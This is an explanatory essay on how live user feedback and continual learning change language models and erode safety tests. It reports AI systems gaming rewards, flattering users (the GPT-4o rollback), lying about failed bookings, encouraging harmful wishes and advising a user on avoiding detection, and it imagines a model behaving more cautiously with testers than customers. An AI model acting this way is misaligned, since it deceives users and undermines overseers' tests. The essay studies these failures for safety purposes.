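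This is a reasonable argument for code that visibly fails, but Composer's own hacks show its limits. A bug report is useful only if it reaches someone who acts on it, and both hacks increased the live reward. A broken tool call may well have annoyed the customer, but the training program discarded that example. To catch the needless questions, somebody had to notice that edits were declining.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is a harder case for Cursor's argument, because users rewarded the hack themselves. Han and colleagues compared three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, next to fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety:

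| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase raises them from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. People tend to leave them at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. The most strongly trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

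In the live test, the model with the worst case of the problem ranked first. Users' reactions would therefore have misled Han and colleagues, who found the problem by reading the chatbot's answers and counting phrases. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

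Some harms are even less likely to produce a complaint. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

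Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. We would expect this pattern if users gave low ratings only for harms they noticed. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers often identified the second kind of case by the user's regret, which partly explains the low ratings. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody can tell how the same user would have rated a better answer.

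Developers can replace raw ratings with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues also tested one trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest had little effect on how often the answers were harmful. A developer can evidently weaken the incentive by rewarding qualities besides approval, but this model did not reliably prevent harmful answers.

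Cursor's reply therefore depends on what the user can see and how soon. In the hour or so before Composer's feedback arrives, a developer will notice that a program doesn't start, but probably not that it has a security hole that someone will exploit months later.

### Training on users who are easy to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because testing the worst cases on real people would be unethical. In each round, the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked with users played by another language model, which rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

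They tried four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Conversations with no mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Help that came before an enjoyable experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
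| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The chatbot had already received safety training, and it behaved almost entirely well at the start, except in some conversations about risky choices. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether it was all right to take medicines from work and sell them. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection. Models of up to 27 billion weights from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

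In the booking setting, users could not see that the booking tool had failed, so they could not penalize the model for lying about it. Kongsilp's customers also could not see that the agent they thanked had not done the work.

Most real people in therapy would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with only a small share of users who did. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and these users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

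A rough calculation shows why training rewards this behavior and why it is hard to spot. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 8, while the susceptible 2% rate honest advice 3 and encouragement 8. If the model gives everyone honest advice, its average rating is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9. If it encourages only the susceptible users, the average is 8.0. A manager watching the average would see it rise by only a tenth of a point.

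In another version, half of the users were susceptible, and the only sign of this in their profiles was their favourite colour. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In a further test, both kinds of user were given identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

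Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect most of this harmful behaviour. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. The benchmarks contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first mixed general safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer while still encouraging harmful wishes. This was probably because the safety examples were more like the benchmarks than like the therapy conversations.

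The second remedy used a language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced one form of deception with another. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from making the trip. If admitting the error earned a rating of 3, discouraging the user earned 6 and lying earned 9, a filter that caught only the lie would leave discouragement as the most rewarding option. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that had passed.

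These experiments show how exploitable feedback affects training, but they can't show how much of that feedback a real product receives. The booking tool failed every time, and the team concedes that its advice setting was unrealistic because risky choices always turned out enjoyable. The result with 2% of users is more relevant to real products because it requires only a small minority to give exploitable feedback.

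### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product came from a batch release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in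 check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, the model went through the usual checks and generally did well on automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The small group of customers who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

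The withdrawal took longer than the release:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The new model reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
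| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later in the day |

The last entry comes from an announcement by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

This failure could have happened without immediate updates, and a longer delay with the same tests would have changed little, because none of the tests covered the problem. The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which had also become part of the reward, so it was not an independent check. A model that learns to exploit a measure used as both reward and test will pass the test.

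OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to try some models with volunteers first. A company that updates its model every few hours could add sycophancy tests fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding time for expert testers, who were the only people to notice anything wrong before the release.

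### How much sycophancy comes from users?

Research in 2026 has complicated the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers: HH-RLHF (made by paid workers), Chatbot Arena (made by visitors to a public site for comparing models) and Community Alignment (made by annotators from five countries). A language model judged how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

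The figures below give the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
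| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is justified, because people like a model to agree with them when they are right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. This is worrying for live systems because, of the three groups, Arena's voters were the most like a product's customers. They were ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. But the two answers in an Arena comparison usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways.

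*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of their training. On three sycophancy tests, the models scored at least 92% as high before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SmolLM3, for example, sided with users' stated opinions 71% of the time after its initial training on general text and 92% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training did not change that figure.

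One of the three tests counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such counts combine two things: how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training mostly changes the firmness, so a falling count doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less responsive to pressure.

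Yang and colleagues' results rule out the simple explanation that a neutral model learns to flatter only from people's preferences. They fit Shapira and colleagues' formula fairly well, since approval can strengthen only what a model already does, and can add little when the score is already above 90%. But they don't show that live feedback is safe, because the three models learned from fixed public datasets, whereas a live product would train repeatedly on its own customers' ratings.

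A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

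## What happens when each update changes the data for the next?

People who rate or correct a chatbot are reacting to answers that its current weights produced. An update that changes those answers also changes the feedback used for the next update. The earlier calculation in which fifty updates turned occasional agreement into near-constant agreement held users' preferences fixed, but in a real product the data can change as the model changes.

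### When a loop settles and when it grows

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank later retrains its model on the result.

Suppose a writing assistant trains on the messages its users finally send. Left to themselves, users put 10 emoji in every 100 messages, but they also pick up some of the assistant's habits. If the assistant uses θₜ emoji per 100 messages, its users add a further εθₜ to their own 10. Training then fits the assistant to what they sent:

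$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

| Influence on users, ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (users react against it) | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | grows without limit |

The balance point is 10/(1 − ε), and each round multiplies the distance from it by ε, so the loop settles only if ε lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version, in which retraining settles if ε is below γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the loss and β is how strongly its gradient responds to changes in the weights or the data. They also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any of the theorem's conditions is missing. Large language models don't meet the curvature condition, so the theorem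 doesn't guarantee that retraining them will settle.

A feedback loop can converge on a bad outcome. With ε at 0.9, the assistant ends up using ten times as many emoji as its users would have chosen. By then it also matches their messages perfectly, so testing it on recent user data would not reveal the problem.

Hardt (2026) is more optimistic. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that a signal the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, can survive even strong feedback if training limits the size of the model's predictions. For language models, suppose 10% of each round's training text is fresh human writing and the latest model wrote the rest. The gap between the model and human writing then shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text in a growing pool, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times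 as many rounds as have already passed. Under the same formula, a model trained with no fresh human text stays exactly where it is.

### A model that trains on its own text

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) tested that last case and found a worse result. The experiment used models of 125 million, 760 million and 3 billion weights that keep learning during use. After every chunk of 1,024 tokens, the model takes a training step on that chunk, which changes some of the layers nearest its output.

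Each run began with about 8,000 tokens from a book, then the model wrote 105 chunks of its own. At intervals, the team measured how well the model predicted later passages from the same book, then restored its state so that the test couldn't affect the run. One version kept every update from its own text, while the other discarded those updates but still kept the text in context. Across six books, with five runs per book, the team compared how much each version's predictions worsened.

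The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. When the loss rises by one nat, the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

| Model size | Loss added by keeping the updates | Fall in the typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.01 nats | 20-fold |
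| 760 million | 6.00 nats | 400-fold |
| 3 billion | 0.40 nats | 1.5-fold |

The middle model's loss rose from 2.79, equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, to 8.94, equivalent to choosing among about 7,600. With its updates discarded, its loss ended at 2.94, or about 19 tokens. The largest model degraded least, but it also had a different training history, so the figures don't show how damage changes with size.

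The two versions stayed close over the first 16,000 tokens, the length of an earlier test of this learning method, so a test that short would not have revealed the damage.

The cause was not specific to these models. Luo and colleagues also used Adam to update some of the ordinary weights of Qwen3-4B, and keeping the updates from its own text added 1.23 nats. They found no clear effect at a tenth of the learning rate. At the higher rate, training on human text instead improved Qwen's predictions by 0.17 nats, so the updating method itself was sound.

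### Which link does the damage?

To test whether machine-written text was harmful in itself, the team had a frozen copy of the original model generate every chunk while a second copy trained on the output. The second copy still updated after each chunk, but its updates could no longer affect the text it trained on next. This removed 98.3% of the added loss for the smallest model, leaving 0.05 nats, and 98.8% for the middle one, leaving 0.07 nats.

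The frozen writer helps because its text can't deteriorate. If an update makes one phrase slightly too likely, the frozen writer still uses that phrase as often as before, so later training corrects the learner. In the closed loop, the model with the error writes the next chunk of training text, so nothing corrects it. In a related run, 99% of the four-token sequences in the closed loop's final text were repeats, compared with 1% of the frozen writer's.

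The decline was worse because the model chose only among the most likely tokens, those that together held 95% of the probability. Its training text therefore left out the rarest ones. Allowing every token cut the added loss from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but the loss was still rising steeply at the end. Hardt's formula doesn't predict this decline because it assumes unlimited data, in which chance errors don't occur. Users' independent mistakes can cancel out because correct examples keep arriving, but a model's own text adds no new information about what is correct.

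Bad text can harm a model by sitting in its context or by changing its weights. Luo and colleagues separated these effects by recording a degraded stream and giving it to models that had been reading other books. For the smallest model, reading the recording without training added 1.61 nats. Reading and training on the same tokens added 3.87 nats, of which the updates accounted for 2.27. For the largest model, the updates added 0.19 nats. Starting a new conversation would clear the bad text from the context but would not undo the changes to the weights.

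The team also tested single updates. They copied the smallest model just before it trained on a chunk, let one copy keep the update and the other discard it, and tested both on the next human passage. On average, the update improved the model's predictions of the chunk it came from but worsened its predictions of the human passage. The table shows the cost of one update on that passage, in nats, at four points in the stream:

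| How the model had been learning | Chunk 1 | Chunk 33 | Chunk 65 | Chunk 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping updates from its own text | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| Discarding those updates | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Keeping updates from the frozen writer's text | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the closed loop, the last update tested did about 18 times as much harm as the first. Both the model and the text it generated had changed by then, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. This harm is an example of the interference described earlier. The more the gradient for the generated chunk opposed the gradient for the human passage, the more harm the update did.

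### Why distance was a poor warning sign

An operator might hope to catch such a loop by measuring how far the weights have moved. In a comparison on eight books, this would have pointed at the wrong model:

| Training text | Distance moved, relative to the size of the original weights | Final loss on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening human text only | 0.5% | 3.68 |
| The model's own text | 0.9% | 6.51 |
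| The frozen writer's text | 1.4% | 3.75 |
| Human text throughout | 1.8% | 3.32 |

The model whose weights moved farthest made the best predictions. Distance doesn't show whether the weights moved in a useful direction. In the toy coding agent, the step that made it careless with backups moved the weights by about 1.5, but they would have had to move 6.4 to handle both kinds of file well.

Average harm can also mislead, because a few streams may account for most of it. The team took passages from 24 of the degraded streams and measured how much harm each did when three other models trained on it. Late in the streams, the average harm was 0.75 nats, but the median was only 0.006. All the values above 0.5 nats came from four streams, which exceeded that level in all three models. None of the four had been that harmful at the start, but once a stream exceeded 0.5 nats, every later passage sampled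 from it did too. We would expect this pattern if a stream can enter a bad state by chance and the loop then keeps it there, although the experiment doesn't establish what caused the change in those four. If every user had a separate adapter, most might notice nothing while a few received a badly damaged model.

### Human text at regular intervals

Luo and colleagues then replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with human ones, and the model trained on both kinds. These runs used longer books, on which the loop did less damage to begin with:

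| Human chunks | Spacing | Longest run of the model's own chunks | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | even | 3 | 0.07 |
| 21 | even | 4 | 0.08 |
| 11 | even | 8 | 0.44 |
| 33 | in bursts | 12 | 0.72 |
| 5 | even | 17 | 1.03 |
| 0 | none | 105 | 1.19 |

The damage rises with the length of the longest uninterrupted run of the model's own text. Eleven evenly spaced human chunks limited the damage at least as well as 33 in bursts, although the margins of error for the last four rows overlap. Hardt's formula would not predict an effect of spacing, since it multiplies one factor per round and their order doesn't matter. Resetting the weights every eight chunks, or checking each update on human text before keeping it, also prevented most of the damage.

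The same kind of loop can harm an agent that learns from its own actions. Qwen3-4B completed 16% of shopping tasks perfectly without updates, but only 10.5% after training on its own actions. When it learned from actions chosen by a frozen copy of itself, it completed 18%. Training on its own actions still raised its average score, which includes partial credit, from 0.33 to 0.44, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen an improvement. On household tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 87% of unfamiliar tasks without updates. When it kept every update from its own actions, it solved none of them in two of three runs.

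### What changes when users reply?

None of these models learned from a user's correction. In the book experiments, they trained on everything they wrote, good or bad. OpenClaw-RL also trains on its own answers, but users' replies determine which answers become more likely. Outside information probably also explains why training on a model's own answers protected its old abilities in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where a program checked the answers.

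Users can have the same effect by selecting which outputs a model trains on. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that models planned better after training on selected outputs from earlier versions. It also proves that such training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for whatever passes the selection. If users select the outputs, they set a reward that the developer may find hard to control.

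With live feedback, the updated weights still determine what users can react to. Suppose developers would accept a certain kind of Tab suggestion 30% of the time, which is above the 25% break-even point in Cursor's simplified reward. They still have a 38% chance of accepting two or fewer of the first ten, which would make the suggestion look like a loss. If training then suppresses it, Tab gets few further reactions that could correct the mistake. The opposite error tends to correct itself, because a model that shows too many suggestions collects plenty of rejections. Composer's habit of asking questions instead of editing had a similar side effect, because it left users with no edit to accept or reject.

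Users' replies can interrupt the loop if they contain something the model did not supply. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much people echo ChatGPT in the WildChat logs. English-speaking users were 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a common noun just after ChatGPT had used it. In two collections of conversations between people, the figure was 10 to 13 points. Some of this reflects a shared topic, and for small words such as articles and pronouns the effect was under 4 points. *Mind the Style* (2026) found no clear sign that people adopted a chatbot's style in short conversations about navigation. Users appear to supply much of their own wording, so a loop through their replies should usually be weaker than one through the model's own text.

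Outside replies don't always contain new information. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, updated agents every five steps during simulated household tasks, using either the agent's own messages or the environment's responses. Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.7% of tasks without updates, 53.1% when trained on its own messages and 51.0% when trained on the environment's responses. Training on the responses did not work better, perhaps because an agent that reopens the same empty drawer gets the same response. When the training program gave less weight to repeated word sequences, the success rates rose to 55.7% and 55.5%, respectively. A user who rephrases one complaint five times may likewise give the model little new to learn from.

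Users' preferences can also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a model that trains on the outputs its users pick, while their preferences drift towards whatever it produces. If the model trains only on those outputs, one with a large enough head start takes over completely and users come to prefer it, so the result depends on which output starts ahead. With enough fixed reference data mixed in, the outcome is the same from any starting point. These mathematical results rest on assumptions about how users behave, and the paper's experiments with image and text models don't measure how fast real preferences drift.

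### A slower loop between releases

Batch training resembles the frozen-writer experiment while one version stays in service. All the conversations collected in that time come from the same weights, so training the next version can't change those conversations. Once the developer releases the next version, users react to its answers instead, and those conversations become the data for the following update.

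Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues compared deploying a model after every example with deploying it after many in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). They proved that both schedules reach the same stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. In their simulations, deploying after every example worked better when that influence was small, and waiting worked better when it was large.

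The emoji example shows how much the update schedule can matter. With ε at 0.9, a quarterly release that fits the new data fully takes the assistant from 10 emoji per 100 messages to 19. If the assistant instead updated every five hours, as Composer does, and each update moved it only a tenth of the way towards the latest data, it would reach about 99 after the quarter's 437 updates. The quarterly schedule would need 42 releases, or more than ten years, to reach that level. This assumes that users' habits keep pace with the updates, but people may take weeks to pick up a habit, which would slow the drift under the five-hour schedule. A quarterly schedule also gives the developer more time to notice and correct the trend, provided someone compares the new model with something other than recent user data.

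A live system that needs on-policy data, as Tab does, can't simply use a frozen model to generate the outputs it learns from. Its data stays relevant because it comes from the current model, but each update therefore changes the data for the next.

Loops between batch releases already exist. According to *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, the web text used to train GPT-3.5 included GPT-3 outputs that users had selected and shared. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what can happen to beliefs in such a loop. Users treat the model as an independent source, although it has learned from them, so both sides count the same evidence twice. In their equations, a group of *n* users and one model becomes confident in something false if

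$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where λ₁ is how much the model trusts each user's stated belief and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the model's. With 100 users, values just above 0.1 are enough. In reality, trust in any one person's view probably falls as the group grows, so the formula doesn't mean that a product with millions of users must go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat. After some new GPT versions came out, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, although in other cases it grew over time. The timing of the drops fits a loop between releases, but a new version could also change what people write simply by changing what they use the chatbot for.

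## How long does a safety test or legal approval stay valid?

A safety test measures the version of the model tested. If a developer tests each quarterly release and then doesn't change the weights until the next one, the results apply to the model people use for those three months. Cursor replaces Composer's weights about every five hours, so by the end of a week-long test its customers would be using a version about 33 updates newer than the one tested.

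The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes tests of such a system as having a half-life, which suggests that their validity declines steadily. It can also drop suddenly, as in the model-editing experiments, where ROME looked harmless after ten edits but not after a hundred.

### How CodeBot outgrows its tests

The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before its release, CodeBot refused to write malware, gave only limited help with known vulnerabilities and wrote secure code by default. The group describes three ways these findings could stop being true within six months.

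Security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons might teach CodeBot how to exploit them. Its original test would then understate what it can do. CodeBot might also learn to give in when users object to a refusal. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who say "I'm a security professional" are telling the truth. Giving in pleases all 100, and any harm done by the other five never appears in the feedback, so training on user satisfaction makes CodeBot easier to persuade.

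CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with customers. Testing more often would not solve this and could make it worse. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) warns that a model may overfit to tests that developers run repeatedly, especially if its answers feed back into training. Developers can keep test conversations out of the training data, much as Yandex filters out traffic from models it is only evaluating. But if they keep choosing whichever version does best on the same test, they still fit the model to that test.

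All three scenarios are hypothetical. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that arguments about malware would put CodeBot's refusals at more risk than ordinary bug fixes would.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development, then test and release it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, says this order gives safety training a "last-mover advantage". The essay argues that safety training loses this advantage when a model keeps learning after release, because the final changes then come from whatever the model encounters in use.

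The essay treats this as a further training phase with a different goal, doing well at the assigned job. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and a model might change in similar ways. One of the essay's examples is OpenClaw-RL's simulated student. An agent that learns to make homework look human-written also learns to help hide something from a teacher.

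Learning during use can also undo decisions about what a model should know. Some developers remove dangerous information from the main training data, but a model that keeps learning could pick it up later from documents and conversations. Developers can filter the new data too, but an attacker can supply a harmful lesson one innocent-looking example at a time, whereas a company offering fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training begins.

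Chan gives two examples of safety methods that assume a fixed model. One is the model card, a published document that reports a model's test results. The other is the reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, which Chan considers too expensive to repeat. Cursor does run reinforcement learning on Composer every few hours, but its reward is based on how customers respond to code, and general safety training has to cover far more situations.

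A developer may not need to repeat all of the safety training. The essay suggests a small amount of training on the model's character before each daily release, which would make safety training the last step again. This could work for a company that releases new weights every few hours or days, but a system that updates after every answer leaves little time for it. It might also fail where the users' rewards are strong, as mixing in safety examples failed in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting.

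Fast updates also have a safety benefit, because a developer who discovers a dangerous habit in a model could start training it away the same day. The essay lists this as an advantage of continual learning but leaves open whether methods that teach new skills quickly will teach good behaviour equally well.

### Session-only updates, and fixed models that change

The essay describes these risks as much more serious when updates can move the model arbitrarily far from the tested version and nobody can see what it has learned. If a system discards its adapter after each conversation, as SOMA does, every new conversation starts from the tested weights. Sessions also have a limited length, so testers can run whole sessions with learning switched on, as Feng and colleagues did with twelve-message conversations.

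Saved notes are even easier to check. The essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough for systems that learn through text within limits. It also describes AI companies as fairly unlikely to offer the public a model with unlimited, unreadable updates, unless such models prove much more capable and open-source developers release them first.

A safety test can stop being valid even if the model's weights stay fixed. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within a conversation, learning through stored information and learning through changes to the system's parameters. The first two are already common, and either can make a model with the same weights answer the same question differently. Memory built up over months is especially hard to reproduce in a test, because testers can invent thousands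 of notes but would struggle to imitate how real events led to one another.

Developers also change prompts, tools and filters, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's standing instructions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) therefore lists prompts, tools, safeguards and human oversight, along with retraining, as things that can alter a system's risks. CERRE is a European think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft.

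A safety test can stop being valid because a different system has changed. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation will be and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first has classed as high-risk. The maker of the first system then retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If some of them move from high-risk to low-risk, the second system will wait longer before raising the alarm for them. Nobody has changed the second system, but its tests relied on the old risk scores.

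An operator can usually copy a prompt or set of notes, restore it and retest it. If the model's weights change during deployment, the operator can do this only from a saved checkpoint, and may have to do so for thousands of versions.

### How many tests would each version need?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 requests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when *p* is 0.0001:

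$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

Each version therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. A release every five hours makes 1,752 versions a year. Chan also imagines a world in which each of the 500 companies on the Fortune 500 list has its own model, updated every minute. The yearly totals are:

| Release schedule | Versions per year | Clean trials per year |
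|---|---|---|
| One model, every quarter | 4 | 120,000 |
| One model, every five hours | 1,752 | 52 million |
| 500 models, every minute | 263 million | 7.9 trillion |

A large company could afford 52 million simple trials a year, which would cost about $525,000 if generating and grading a short answer costs one cent. If each trial is instead a long agent task that costs $2, the total is $105 million a year. If a person spends five minutes judging each answer, one version takes 2,500 hours of work, and the next version is due in five hours. For a single shared model, then, tests that need long tasks or human judgement are a bigger obstacle than the number of trials.

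A test that allows no failures also rejects many good versions. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. At Composer's pace, a developer would reject about 450 such versions a year. The developer could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,400 trials to support the same claim.

A clean result doesn't rule out rare failures, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 40,000 failures a day for a product with as many requests as Cursor's Tab. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but an attacker searches for the few requests that make the model fail.

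Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues conclude that developers can't fully test every update to a general-purpose system that learns often and separately for each user. The figures support this conclusion most clearly where each user or company has its own model.

### When can a developer reuse old results?

A developer can reduce testing by combining results from several versions, for example by running 1,000 trials on each of 30 consecutive versions instead of 30,000 on each. If all the trials are clean, the average failure rate over the 30 versions is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. With a new version every five hours, this cuts the yearly total from 52 million trials to 1.75 million. But the developer learns less about each version. A single bad version could fail 30 times in 10,000 without pushing the average above the limit. The combined result also arrives only after about six days,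 when customers have already used most of the versions.

Another way is to repeat only the tests that a change could affect. According to CERRE, the European Commission's Blue Guide to product rules allows this when a manufacturer modifies a product. For example, a carmaker that replaces the seat fabric has no reason to test the brakes again. Neural networks rarely have such clear divisions. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational style made it talk more about goblins. A developer who retested only the model's tone would not have checked for this.

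The rule is more useful when applied to each part of a system separately. If an update changes only one customer's adapter, earlier results remain valid for everyone else. Test results for a filter that inspects users' messages also remain valid if neither the filter nor the messages change. Results for a filter that inspects the model's answers are less likely to remain valid, because an updated model may fail in ways the filter's developers never saw.

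A test can also expire because its answer key goes out of date. Chan suggests checking whether a model's answers stay consistent under changes that shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. That requirement holds even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030, so the test needs no new answer key. However, a car that ignored red lights at all hours would also pass. Chan doesn't expect the method to be sufficient, and notes that researchers have not yet applied it to continual learning.

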